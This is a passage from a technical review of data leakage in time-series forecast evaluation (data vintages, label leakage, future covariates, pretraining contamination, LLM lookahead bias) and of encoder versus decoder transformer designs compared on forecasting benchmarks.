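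Causal attention has an advantage here. Toto 2.0 alternates causal attention along time with attention across series, as Biswas and El Karoui describe. If the patches are aligned by date and the scaling uses only earlier values, B's patch for late May contains nothing from June, so B's longer history causes no leak. If the patches are not aligned, the causal model leaks too. Both tests can detect such leaks if the tester changes the later values in every series of the group.

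### What the mask guarantees

A causal mask prevents attention along time from passing information from later positions to earlier ones. The model as a whole prevents this only if its scaling, its other layers and its links between series do too.

If a researcher cuts every series at the same forecast point before scaling, none of the faults described here can leak later target values into the forecast, because the program does not have them. Even a model with Zamba2's faulty code would give a valid forecast from this input, though a leak during training could still have made the forecast less accurate.

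When a model forecasts from many points in a single pass, in training or in testing, the mask is essential, and every other processing step must also keep out future values. A researcher who tests a decoder this way can check the results with little computation by cutting the series off at a few of the forecast points and running the model again. If the new forecasts differ from the originals by more than rounding error, the single-pass results are not valid.

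## Does cutting the record at the forecast point keep future information out of the data?

Cutting a record at the forecast point removes the rows with later dates, but the remaining rows can still contain later information. An agency may have revised an official figure since the forecast date, a hospital may have finalised a diagnosis code after the date recorded for it, and a column of "known" future weather may hold later observations rather than forecasts. A pretrained model's weights may also reflect data from the period it has to forecast. A causal decoder and a history-only encoder can receive the same values and train on the same archives, so neither model's attention mask prevents any of these leaks.

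### Figures that change after publication

Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of GDP growth within weeks of the end of a quarter, then revise it as fuller data arrive. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, cite a review by the economist Dean Croushore that puts the average revision, up or down, at more than one percentage point of annualised growth.

A researcher who downloads the series today and cuts it in 2015 therefore gets today's figures under 2015's dates. Economists avoid this by using vintages, which are snapshots of a dataset as it stood at a given time. Let $y_t^{(v)}$ be the value for period $t$ in vintage $v$. If the figure for the current period is not out yet, a forecaster at time $T$ has the first series below, while cutting the latest vintage $L$ gives the second:

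$$y_1^{(T)}, \dots, y_{T-1}^{(T)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad y_1^{(L)}, \dots, y_T^{(L)}$$

A new vintage of a series adds one value and can also change any of the earlier ones. A causal mask does not block these revisions, because the revised value for period $t$ sits at position $t$, where the mask permits it.

Revised figures are still valid for scoring a forecast. Carriero and colleagues score their forecasts against the vintage published about six months after the target date, because the first releases are noisy.

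A test can use vintages only if someone kept them. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis archives past releases of US data, but the first monthly vintage of its FRED-MD collection dates from August 1999, so a test using those vintages cannot start earlier.

### Records dated before anyone had them

A database entry can become available after the event it describes. Hospital diagnosis codes are prone to this because staff can revise them during a stay and finalise them only after discharge. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, tested how much these codes reveal about death in hospital. Of the 422,534 admissions they used from MIMIC-IV, a public database, 2.0% ended in death. A logistic regression given only the codes from the same admission predicted death with an AUC of 97.6%. The codes that most raised the predicted odds of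 death included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care.

Ramadan and colleagues split the admissions into training and test sets by date. This could not remove the leak, because each admission's own record still contained the late codes. Some of the clues were also hard to spot. For example, the code for a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important in one model, perhaps because clinicians record such minor problems when a patient is stable.

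They then examined 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC data. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome of the current admission, and 37 of the 92 used that admission's codes as inputs, although the database's documentation warns against it. They did not measure how much the codes inflated each study's result, but an AUC of 97.6% from codes alone suggests the effect could be large.

The remedy is to select entries by the time the hospital's system stored them. A "present on admission" flag can't replace that time, because coders assign the flag after they have assigned the codes. MIMIC has no storage times for its codes, so researchers have to leave out the current admission's codes and use those from earlier stays. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a practical guide, likewise warns that coders usually work after discharge and do not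 record when a physician made the diagnosis.

The same mistake occurs in electricity forecasting. European grid operators publish "day-ahead" forecasts of wind and solar output, and several studies have used them to predict the next day's electricity prices. But Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir (2026) point out in *EnergyBench* that the operators publish these forecasts about six hours after the auction that sets the prices closes.

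Clinical notes are harder to judge, because a note with a correct timestamp can reveal the outcome. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, trained a bidirectional model to predict whether spine-surgery patients would go home the day after their operation. The model relied heavily on words such as "discharge" and "dc", even though the researchers had filtered the notes by time. If a surgeon writes "anticipate discharge tomorrow" before the forecast point, using that note is not leakage, but the surgeon learns nothing new from the forecast. When Cho and colleagues hid such words in the training notes and retrained the model, its probabilities became better calibrated, but it found fewer of the next-day discharges.

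For longer stays, their time filter removed notes from the day before discharge onwards, so the choice of notes could depend on a discharge date the hospital would not yet know.

### Future weather in the inputs

Some covariates are known in advance, such as public holidays or a shop's announced prices. Tomorrow's temperature is not known, but researchers testing on old data often use the recorded temperature because they have no archive of old forecasts. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) treats ERA5 reanalysis data as perfect weather forecasts and acknowledges that these data are unavailable at prediction time. *$t_0$* (2026) describes a public benchmark for electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, that also gives models the actual temperature on the day they forecast.

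Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, measured how much this can matter. They gave Chronos-2 either no future covariates, the actual future values, or those values with random noise added. They set the size of the noise by fitting a standard statistical model to each covariate and measuring the model's typical error on later data. The table gives the mean absolute error of the electricity demand forecasts that Chronos-2 made without further training.

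| Future covariates | New England | California |
|---|---|---|
| None | 497 | 604 |
| Actual values | 266 | 550 |
| Half the noise | 303 | 618 |
| Full noise | 380 | 733 |

In New England, the actual covariate values cut the error by 46%, but fully noisy covariates cut it by only 24%. In California, fully noisy covariates made the forecasts 21% worse than using none. A researcher who tested only with actual values would have recommended covariates in both places. The losses in live use could be larger or smaller, because the artificial noise is independent from hour to hour, while a real weather forecast may be too warm for a whole afternoon.

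EnergyBench uses weather forecasts that forecasters could actually have had. It is a live benchmark in which every model forecasts the next day's electricity prices, demand, and wind and solar output at 11:30, half an hour before the market closes. A run of a weather model counts as available only if

$$\text{start of the run} + \text{publication delay} \le \text{cut-off}$$

In summer, 11:30 in Brussels is 09:30 UTC. The German weather model ICON-EU has an allowed delay of 3.5 hours, so its 06:00 run just qualifies. The American GFS and the European IFS have a delay of 7 hours, so EnergyBench has to use their midnight runs.

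Weather forecasts chosen this way still cut the error of each of the ten foundation models that ran both with and without them by 37% to 51% over the first 32 live days. Those days all fell in one autumn, so the size of the gain may change. Genov and colleagues also build the past covariates from the forecasts available on each day, so a model can learn how demand relates to forecast temperature, which is what it will receive in use. This requires an archive of old forecasts. The archive did not go back far enough for two models that train on two years of data, so their training data match how far ahead each forecast was made but not always the exact run.

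### Weights trained on the test period

Cutting the record at the forecast point keeps future values out of the model's input, but the model may still have learned about them in training. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, distinguish direct leakage, in which a model trains on the test series itself, from indirect leakage, in which it trains on other series that cover the test period and were affected by the same events.

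Direct leakage is common because developers draw training data and benchmarks from the same public archives. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets through 22 foundation models and found that only 6% had never been used to train any of them. Overlaps are hard to spot because archives rename and rescale their data. One electricity dataset appears as "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014", "Electricity" and "ECL" in different collections.

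Researchers at Salesforce compared an earlier Moirai model, whose training data included part of their new test data, with one they trained on a corpus without the overlap. On Seattle road traffic at a medium horizon, the large model's average percentage error was 33% with the overlap and 85% without it. The small model's was 75% with the overlap and 77% without it. Larger models may memorise more, but the two training corpora also differed in other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

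Indirect leakage can occur even if the model never trains on the test series. Suppose a model trains on the German stock index through the crash of early 2020 and then forecasts the American S&P 500 from January 2020. It has learned that share prices fell that March, although its training data contain no American prices.

Meyer and colleagues tested this with a small transformer trained on 484 series, including seven stock indices but not the S&P 500. The index data ended in December 2019 in one version and continued through 2020 in the other. The mean absolute error on the S&P 500 up to the start of May was about 217 for the first version and 190 for the second, which did better in eight of ten training runs. After the crash period, the average errors were almost equal. This is good evidence that the effect exists, but all ten runs concern a single crash.

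The effect was much larger in an experiment on public transport in Madrid. A model predicted metro ridership without having trained on any metro data. Its mean absolute error was 439 when its training data on buses, roads and trains stopped before the test period, and 248 when that data continued through it. Nearly all the training series were closely related to the metro, which is very unusual for a foundation model.

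Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found a much smaller effect of direct leakage in released models. They compared the original Chronos model's forecasts for American rain gauges whose daily records are in its training data with its forecasts for nearby gauges whose records are not. The forecasts were slightly worse for the gauges in the training data. After adjusting for how hard each gauge was to forecast, they concluded that training on a gauge's own record could have reduced the model's loss by at most about 5%.

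To find out why the effect was so small, they planted copies of series in training data and continued training several models on it. The models began to forecast the copied series measurably better after 8 to 80 exposures, except for Moirai, which showed no effect after 320. They estimated that Chronos's original training had used each day of the rain records only about once.

This result covers only one model family and one variable, daily rain, which is hard to predict, so it does not show that foundation models in general are free of leakage. It also provides little evidence about indirect leakage, because both groups of gauges shared the same storms and Chronos's training data include ERA5, which describes the weather on those days.

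Auditors can also check whether a model trained on a given dataset. *TSFMAudit* (2026) tested such a check on 50 recent datasets that six models could not have trained on, and the check correctly cleared 97% of the model-dataset pairs. It therefore raised few false alarms, but this test doesn't measure how many real overlaps the check would miss.

### Language models that have read the outcome

Text written after an event often reports how it ended, so a language model trained on articles from 2009 has probably learned that the bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. If a researcher gives the model news from early 2008 and asks for a forecast, it may recall the failure instead of predicting it. Next-step prediction and masked prediction can both teach a model this fact, so the problem affects both causal and bidirectional models.

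Telling the model to ignore later events does not reliably prevent bias from its knowledge of them. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) cites studies of stock-return prediction in which the bias remained despite such instructions. Masking parts of the text reduces the bias but can also remove information the model needs.

The cleaner remedy is to train models only on text from before a given date. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) did this for a bidirectional model, ChronoBERT, and a causal one, ChronoGPT, with a version of each for every year from 1999 to 2024. To test both on stock returns, they used the previous year's version to turn each year's company headlines into lists of numbers, from which a regression predicted the next day's returns. They then simulated buying the tenth of stocks with the highest predictions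 and selling short the tenth with the lowest, from 2008 to mid-2023. The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by its volatility. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tests.

| | ChronoBERT | ChronoGPT | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Bidirectional | Causal | Causal |
| Parameters | 149 million | 124 million | 8 billion |
| Training text ends | Year before the news | Year before the news | 2023 |
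| GLUE, 1999 and 2024 versions | 84.7 and 85.5 | 75.4 and 75.6 | 86.3 (one version) |
| Sharpe ratio | 4.80 | 4.48 | 4.90 |

Llama was trained on text from the whole test period and is over 50 times as large as ChronoBERT, but its Sharpe ratio was not significantly higher. He et al. conclude that lookahead bias is modest in this task. Comparing models within each series supports this conclusion better, because size is not a factor. Later versions, which were trained on text from most of the test period, performed about as well as early ones.

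The result may not carry over to other uses of language models. Here the model only encodes headlines, and a separate regression learns from past returns how to use the encodings. A chatbot asked directly whether a company will fail can use a remembered fact much more easily.

He and colleagues also checked ChronoBERT for leakage by having it fill in the name of the president inaugurated after each US election. No version named a president first elected after its training text ended. This is only weak evidence against leakage, because the 1999 version also failed to name Clinton for the 1992 election, which its training text should have covered.

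Dated models are somewhat less capable, and each new cut-off date requires more training. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which adds instruction-following versions of ChronoGPT, describes them as weaker than current models. It suggests estimating the bias by comparing their results with those of undated models of similar size.

### MACROCAST and the cost of clean training

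MACROCAST applies the same idea to economic series. It is a recurrent network with one million parameters rather than a transformer, and it trains in two stages:

1. The model learns general forecasting from about ten million artificial series, which contain no real observations. This takes about 28 hours on one graphics processor, and the developers do it only once.
2. For each monthly vintage, the software fits standard economic models to the data published by then, simulates new series from them and adds blocks resampled from the vintage itself. The network then trains on these data for about nine minutes.

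Each monthly update, including the simulations, takes less than 45 minutes, so a test with 300 monthly forecast points takes at most about nine days of computing. Running the same test with a model of several hundred million parameters would be far too expensive for most institutions.

Carriero and colleagues tested MACROCAST on 123 US series from August 1999 to December 2024. They divided each model's error by that of a simple autoregression, which predicts a series from its own last value. One month ahead, the median ratio was 0.971 for MACROCAST and 0.977 for Chronos-2. Twelve months ahead, the ratios were 0.995 and 0.996. MACROCAST evidently remained competitive while avoiding the leaks, though neither model improved much on the autoregression for the typical series.

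Chronos-2 was much better at forecasting housing, with a median ratio of 0.762 at twelve months against 0.921 for the other model. It may have trained on what happened to the housing market, or it may have learned more from its wider training data. The test cannot separate these explanations, because the two models also differ in size and architecture.

MACROCAST also involves some hindsight. Carriero and colleagues used earlier work based on the full revised data to decide which series to exclude and which formula to use for transforming each series. They also borrowed the designs of the artificial series from recent forecasting models. These uses of hindsight are small and much less serious than training on the outcomes.

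### Scoring only on later outcomes

A test of undated models has to use outcomes from after their training. Meyer and colleagues argue that one cut-off must apply to all series and all models in a comparison. If the newest model's training data end in June 2026, every model's test should start after that month. Splitting each series at its own date would allow the indirect leakage seen in the Madrid experiment. But each new model moves the cut-off forward and leaves less data for the test.

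Testing on data from after a model's release satisfies this rule, but the researcher may already know the outcomes. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) makes this distinction about its own test, whose forecasts were made after the target hours had passed. A researcher who knows the outcomes can still choose a test period or error measure that favours one model, or use revised inputs by mistake.

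In a live test, the models make their forecasts before the outcomes exist, which closes all four routes if the organisers store each forecast when the model makes it. *TS-Arena* (2025) does this for energy series, and EnergyBench does it for European electricity markets. FUTURE-TS ranks models only on outcomes that were unavailable when developers froze the models, and its main benchmark excludes entries whose developers do not declare the training data. Its first version does not yet include repeated live rounds.

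Live tests are slow, and their early rankings are uncertain. Live tests also cannot show how a model would have performed in the 2008 financial crisis. Testing that requires data vintages from the time and models trained only on data from before the forecast date.

A drop in accuracy on later data doesn't measure past leakage, because conditions change. Yang and colleagues found that rainfall after June 2024 was easier for Chronos to forecast than rainfall from 2010 to 2014. This difference was about twice the difference between gauges inside and outside the training data. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) points out that a later test also doesn't make a subject new to the model. A model trained on electricity demand up to 2025 may use what it learned to forecast demand in 2026. That forecast is valid, but it doesn't show how well the model would forecast a subject it has never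 trained on.

### A checklist for one output forecast

Suppose a researcher wants to test how well a model would have forecast second-quarter output growth on 10 May 2015. The figures and release dates below are invented.

| Candidate input | Permitted? | What to use |
|---|---|---|
| First-quarter growth: 1.2% when published on 30 April, 2.4% in today's database | Only as published | 1.2% |
| Growth in 2014, revised in March 2015 | Yes | The March revision, not today's figures |
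| April employment, published on 8 May | Yes | The figure of 8 May |
| April industrial production, published on 15 May | No | The March figure, as it stood on 10 May |
| Working days in June | Yes | The calendar |
| Oil price in June | No | A forecast or futures price from 10 May or earlier |
| Output gap | Only if recomputed | An estimate from the data available on 10 May |
| Pretrained weights | Only if the training data were available by 10 May | A dated model, or one trained on artificial series |

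Cutting today's database at 10 May by the date of each entry would get several of these wrong. For example, it would include the revised 2.4% and the April production figure. This can greatly change the measured error, even for the simplest forecast, which repeats the last quarter's growth. If second-quarter growth turns out to be 2.5%, that forecast is off by 1.3 percentage points with the figure available on 10 May, but by only 0.1 with the revised one.

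The last row rules out most foundation models for this test, including Chronos-2. To use one, the researcher can retrain it on data available by May 2015 or move the test to a period after the model's release. The researcher should also decide in advance which published estimate of second-quarter growth to score the forecasts against.

### Is either design more exposed?

None of these studies trained an encoder and a decoder on the same leaking data and compared how much each gained. A large difference seems unlikely when the leak is in the inputs, because even a logistic regression could exploit the diagnosis codes, and so could any transformer that received them. Exposure to leaking weather data depends on whether a model accepts future covariates. According to Genov and colleagues, Chronos-2, an encoder, and TimesFM, a decoder, both accept them.

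It is less clear whether bidirectional or causal transformers memorise their training data more easily. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, only a small Moirai, a masked encoder, showed no sign of memorising the planted copies. But the models also differed in size, training loss and training schedule, and one encoder is too few to judge the design.

A decoder might memorise faster because it learns from more predictions in each pass over the text. This is conjecture, and encoders may make up for it with more passes. The first ChronoBERT, an encoder, went through its training text more than 70 times, compared with about three times for the first ChronoGPT, a decoder.

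## Which design forecasts numerical time series better?

Once the inputs and training data are free of leakage, the choice between an encoder and a decoder depends on accuracy and compute. In experiments with small models trained from scratch on one dataset, bidirectional encoders usually forecast better, but their lead shrinks to almost nothing as the amount of data grows. Among large pretrained models, the training data, loss and history length seem to matter more than the attention mask.

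### MASE, CRPS and a fair comparison

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a forecast's average error by the average change from one season to the next in the series' own history:

$$\mathrm{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H} |y_t - \hat y_t|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-m}|}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the history, $H$ is the horizon and $m$ is the length of a season, such as 12 for monthly data with a yearly cycle. The six-month example is too short for a yearly cycle, so $m$ is 1. Its history rises by 10 a month, so the denominator is 10. A forecast of 140 and 150 for months 5 and 6 misses the true values of 180 and 200 by 40 and 50, which gives a MASE of 4.5.

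GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 forecasting tasks, then divides this score by the score of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last season. In the example, the naive forecast is 130 for both months and has a MASE of 6, so the normalised score is 0.75. The benchmark takes the geometric mean of the normalised scores over all tasks, so halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out. Some researchers report a skill score instead, which is one minus this mean, or 25% in the example.

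MASE scores a single value for each step. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) scores the whole forecast distribution. It averages the following loss over all quantile levels $q$, and benchmarks approximate it with a handful of levels:

$$\rho_q(y, \hat y^{q}) = \begin{cases} 2q\,(y - \hat y^{q}) & \text{if } y \ge \hat y^{q} \\ 2(1-q)\,(\hat y^{q} - y) & \text{if } y < \hat y^{q} \end{cases}$$

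Suppose a model forecasts 120, 140 and 160 as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for month 5. If the outcome is 180, the losses are 12, 40 and 36, which average 29.3. A wider forecast of 100, 140 and 180 would average only 18.7. If the outcome is 140 instead, the narrow forecast has the lower average loss, 2.7 against 5.3. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the spread of the forecast matches the actual uncertainty.

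A fair test of the attention mask would change only the mask, but encoders and decoders usually also differ in how many losses they compute per pass, how they scale the series and whether they feed their forecasts back in as input. "Equal training" is also ambiguous, because a model with smaller patches uses far more computation over the same number of steps.

### Six attention designs on eight datasets

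Shen and colleagues came closest to a controlled test. They trained six small transformers that varied only in attention pattern. All six had the same number of layers, used the same patches and made direct forecasts. The models received 512 steps of history and forecast the next 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps. For Illness, a short weekly series of influenza-like illness in the United States, they received 120 weeks of history and forecast the next 24 to 60 weeks. The four ETT datasets hold readings from electrical transformers in a power grid.

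The table gives the mean squared error on standardised data, averaged over the four horizons. The second column is the number of series multiplied by their length.

| Dataset | Values in the dataset | Encoder | Prefix decoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | 7 thousand | 1.342 | 1.399 | 2.124 |
| ETTh1 | 122 thousand | 0.474 | 0.520 | 0.552 |
| ETTh2 | 122 thousand | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.441 |
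| ETTm1 | 488 thousand | 0.363 | 0.406 | 0.401 |
| ETTm2 | 488 thousand | 0.290 | 0.306 | 0.324 |
| Weather | 1.1 million | 0.233 | 0.240 | 0.245 |
| Electricity | 8.4 million | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.159 |
| Traffic | 15.1 million | 0.385 | 0.383 | 0.384 |

The encoder's error was 37% lower than the decoder's on Illness and 14% lower on ETTh1, but less than 1% lower on Electricity. On Traffic, the decoder's error was slightly lower. The datasets differ in much more than size, so Shen and colleagues retrained the models on only the most recent 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the training data for Weather, Electricity and Traffic. The encoder's error was much lower than the decoder's with little data, and the gap closed as data were added.

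This experiment also did not use the decoder's main advantage in training, which is that it can learn from a prediction at every position. The models forecast a fixed window directly, and the loss covered only that window, so the decoder learned from no more predictions per pass than the encoder did. The results are therefore some evidence about the effect of the mask itself, but they may understate how well a decoder can forecast when it trains on every position.

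Comparing both designs with the prefix decoder, which is bidirectional over the history but causal over the forecast window, helps to show where the encoder's lead over the decoder comes from. The bidirectional history accounts for 93% of that lead on Illness but none of it on ETTm1, where the whole lead comes from letting the forecast slots exchange information in both directions. On ETTm1, the decoder was slightly better than the encoder at horizons of 96 and 192 steps but much worse at 720 steps, with an error of 0.560 against 0.415.

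The encoder's lead is less secure than it appears in the table. All these models used batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values with statistics from many training examples at once. When Shen and colleagues switched the decoder to layer normalisation, which uses one example at a time, its error on Illness fell from 2.124 to 1.770. Letting the output layer combine all positions of the encoder reduced the error on ETTh1 from 0.474 to 0.410, nearly as much as switching from decoder to encoder did. The tables also don't show how much results varied across repeated training runs, so a difference of 0.001 is not evidence that one design is better.

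The result reverses in the remaining designs, which process the history and the forecast window in separate modules joined by cross-attention. Error was lower with both modules causal than with both bidirectional on six of the eight datasets. The true count is probably seven, because the average reported for the bidirectional version on ETTm1, 0.391, is lower than all four results it averages and so must be wrong. Shen and colleagues conclude that bidirectional attention is better, but their results support this only for models that process the history and the forecast together.

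### The cost of feeding forecasts back

The same study found that the way a model produces its forecast had a much larger effect. When the decoder forecast one patch of 16 steps at a time and took its own output as input, its error on ETTh1 rose from 0.552 to 1.233, an increase almost nine times the difference between the encoder and the direct decoder. On Electricity, where the mask made no real difference, the error rose from 0.159 to 0.465. Forecasting 720 steps this way takes 45 rounds.

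A comparison between a direct encoder and an autoregressive decoder therefore mostly measures the effect of feeding forecasts back, which is easily mistaken for an effect of the mask. But feeding forecasts back doesn't always make a model less accurate. Shen and colleagues also tested ARMA-Attention, an existing decoder that they class as autoregressive. Its error on ETTh1 was 0.406, compared with 0.410 for their best encoder, which combines all the choices that had worked well. The two were within 3% of each other on six of the eight datasets, although the encoder had a much lower error on Illness.

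### Do the designs scale differently?

If the gap closes with more data, it should be small for models that train on billions of time points. *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models* compares encoders and decoders that range from about a thousand to 100 million parameters. They all trained on a collection of 17 billion time points from 39 datasets. They also used the same patch length, 32 steps, and the same kind of output distribution. The main measure was negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigned more probability to what happened.

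In both designs the loss fell roughly as a power of the number of parameters $N$:

$$L(N) \approx \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

$N_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the results. A larger $\alpha$ means a model improves more as it grows. On data from the same datasets as the training data, the encoder had a marginally higher $\alpha$ and a slightly lower loss. On datasets that neither design was trained on, the two scaled almost identically. The abstract describes the encoders as scaling better on familiar data, while the body of the paper calls this a slight advantage.

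Even the slight advantage could partly be noise. The researchers tested each model every thousand training steps on a random tenth of the test data, saw considerable noise, and reported each model's lowest loss. The result on unfamiliar data is also more relevant to a foundation model, because people mostly apply such models to series outside the training data.

### What the switch to a decoder did for Moirai

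In the abstract and conclusion of the Moirai 2.0 report, Liu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over the first Moirai, a masked encoder, to the combination of a decoder and multi-quantile decoding, which carries nine quantiles forward instead of only the median. Their test on GIFT-Eval, in which each table row adds one change to the row above, suggests a different main source of the improvement.

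| Version | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai 1.0 small, an encoder | 0.946 | 0.650 |
| Decoder instead of encoder | 0.929 | 0.647 |
| New training data | 0.850 | 0.580 |
| Quantile loss | 0.744 | 0.553 |
| Multi-quantile decoding | 0.736 | 0.533 |
| Random masking of input patches | 0.772 | 0.560 |
| Several patches per prediction | 0.739 | 0.527 |
| Larger input and output layers (final Moirai 2.0) | 0.728 | 0.516 |

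The decoder accounts for 8% of the total improvement in MASE and 2% of that in CRPS. Adding multi-quantile decoding brings these shares to 12% and 17%. The new data and the quantile loss together account for 85% of the improvement in MASE and 70% of that in CRPS. Some of the gain from the new data may be specific to the GIFT-Eval benchmark, because the new collection includes the training portions of its datasets.

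Each change's share depends on the order in which the changes were made. Random masking made the model worse when Liu and colleagues introduced it, but they kept it because it worked better once the model predicted several patches at a time. A decoder might likewise gain more than an encoder from the new data or the quantile loss. Testing this would require training the old encoder with both, and the table has no row for that combination. Chronos-2 shows that an encoder can work very well with a quantile loss.

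The first step may also have changed more than the mask, because Moirai 1.0 used several patch sizes, Moirai 2.0 uses one, and the table does not show when that changed. The test gives a rough upper limit on how much the mask helped in that step, if none of the accompanying changes made the forecasts worse. It does not support the claim that the decoder was the main reason for the improvement.

### Encoders and decoders with different patch sizes

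*Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) offers a more balanced comparison, between encoders modelled on PatchTST-FM and decoders modelled on the first Toto. Both types had about 255 million parameters and 20 layers, and trained on the same mixture of data for 100,000 steps. The researchers trained most configurations several times from different random starting points and tested them on the 97 GIFT-Eval tasks.

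The encoder improved steadily as its patches got smaller. With a history of 2,048 steps, patches of 8 gave the lowest MASE on 57 of the 97 tasks, against 22 for patches of 16 and fewer for larger ones. The decoder did best with patches of 64, probably again because it feeds its forecasts back. It predicts one patch at a time and appends the median to its input, so smaller patches require more rounds. The decoder's best patch size accordingly grew with the horizon. Patches of 16 had the lowest MASE on the most tasks at short horizons, and patches of 128 did at medium and long ones.

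The most accurate model overall was the encoder with patches of 8. The best decoder, which used patches of 64, remained competitive with about an eighth of the training computation. Most of that difference in computation comes from patch size rather than the masks, since a history of 2,048 steps makes 256 patches of 8 but only 32 patches of 64. An encoder with patches of 16 takes half as much computation to train as one with patches of 8 and is only modestly less accurate.

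The researchers warn against attributing the difference between the two families to the attention pattern alone. Their models also differ in scaling, position labels and output layers, and longer training or equal computation could change the ranking. Two of these differences probably hurt the decoder. It used running statistics without compressing extreme values, although Vilhes and colleagues had found that they work better with compression. It also forecast patch by patch, as the first Toto did, rather than in a single pass like Toto 2.0. A newer decoder might close some of the gap, or smaller patches might help the decoder as they did the encoder.

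The finding that encoders prefer small patches may not be general. Ansari and colleagues found that reducing the patch size of Chronos-2, which is also an encoder, from the usual 16 to 8 lowered its skill score for probabilistic forecasts on GIFT-Eval from 50.1% to 42.8%. Chronos-2 trains on different data and for much longer, and it has attention across series, so the two studies don't directly conflict, but they do show that a developer can't choose a patch size from the mask alone.

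### How the leading models compare

Users mostly choose among finished models, which differ in nearly everything. Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 against many of them on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench. Of the 100 tasks in fev-bench, 68 involve several related series or covariates. The table gives skill scores in per cent, and higher is better. The probabilistic scores use quantile losses that approximate CRPS.

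| Model | Design | fev-bench, MASE | fev-bench, probabilistic | GIFT-Eval, MASE | GIFT-Eval, probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Encoder | 35.5 | 47.3 | 30.2 | 51.4 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Decoder | 30.3 | 42.3 | 29.5 | 51.0 |
| TiRex | Recurrent | 30.0 | 42.6 | 27.6 | 50.2 |
| Toto 1.0 | Decoder | 28.2 | 40.7 | 25.2 | 48.6 |
| Moirai 2.0 | Decoder | 27.3 | 39.3 | 27.2 | 48.4 |
| Moirai 1.1 | Encoder | 20.1 | 34.2 | 9.9 | 39.0 |

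On fev-bench, Chronos-2 leads the best decoder by 5.2 points in MASE skill. Its attention across series, which lets it use covariates and related series, contributes 4.1 points. That leaves only about one point for all other differences, including the bidirectional mask. Attention across series also works with a causal mask along time, as in Toto.

On GIFT-Eval, which consists mainly of single series, Chronos-2 leads TimesFM-2.5 by only 0.7 points in MASE and 0.4 in the probabilistic score. Neither difference is statistically significant. Changes to Chronos-2's training had larger effects. Extending its training to longer histories raised its MASE skill by 2.1 points, while training the shorter-history version on real data alone lowered it by 2.3 points. Reducing the learning rate to a tenth lowered it by 2.2 points. Any of these choices could hide or reverse a 0.7-point lead.

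The two encoders in the table are also 20 points apart on GIFT-Eval, a much larger gap than the one between the best encoder and the best decoder. Comparing only Moirai 1.1 with TimesFM-2.5 would make decoders look much better than encoders.

Ansari and colleagues' comparison does not include PatchTST-FM, Toto 2.0 or TimesFM-3. Khwaja and colleagues tested the first two alongside Chronos-2 on GIFT-Eval in June 2026. They ranked the models on each task by CRPS and averaged the ranks, so lower is better. The three largest Toto 2.0 models came first among foundation models:

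| Model | Design | Parameters | Average CRPS rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toto 2.0, largest | Decoder | 2.5 billion | 20.3 |
| Toto 2.0 | Decoder | 1 billion | 21.1 |
| Toto 2.0 | Decoder | 313 million | 21.4 |
| PatchTST-FM | Encoder | not stated there | 23.1 |
| Chronos-2 | Encoder | 120 million | 23.5 |
| Toto 2.0 | Decoder | 22 million | 26.8 |

Much of Toto's lead over Chronos-2 is probably due to size. Chronos-2 falls between the 22-million- and 313-million-parameter Toto models in both size and rank. If rank improves linearly with the logarithm of size, a Toto 2.0 with 120 million parameters would have a rank of about 23.4, nearly the same as Chronos-2's. This estimate is crude because the smaller Toto models also trained for fewer steps, but it suggests that the mask accounts for little of the difference.

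The order was similar on TIME, a benchmark of 98 tasks built from new datasets to limit overlap with training data. The three largest Toto models again came first, followed by Chronos-2 and PatchTST-FM. On BOOM, Datadog's benchmark of computer-monitoring data, even the Toto model with 4 million parameters finished slightly ahead of Chronos-2. Toto 2.0 had trained on Datadog's monitoring data, so this result is better evidence for the effect of training data than of attention.

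Larger decoders do not always forecast better. The largest Moirai 2.0, with 305 million parameters, had a worse MASE than the smallest, with 11 million (0.743 against 0.728). Liu and colleagues suspect that they had too little training data for the larger models. Khwaja and colleagues attribute Toto's steadier gains with size to a method for transferring training settings from small models to large ones.

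Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, estimated how much size and history matter across 21 models on 23 GIFT-Eval tasks. Their formula for the normalised MASE, $R$, has no term for the architecture:

$$\ln R = 0.966 + 0.0429 \ln H - 0.362 \ln L - 0.00185 \ln N \ln L + 0.0222\,(\ln L)^2$$

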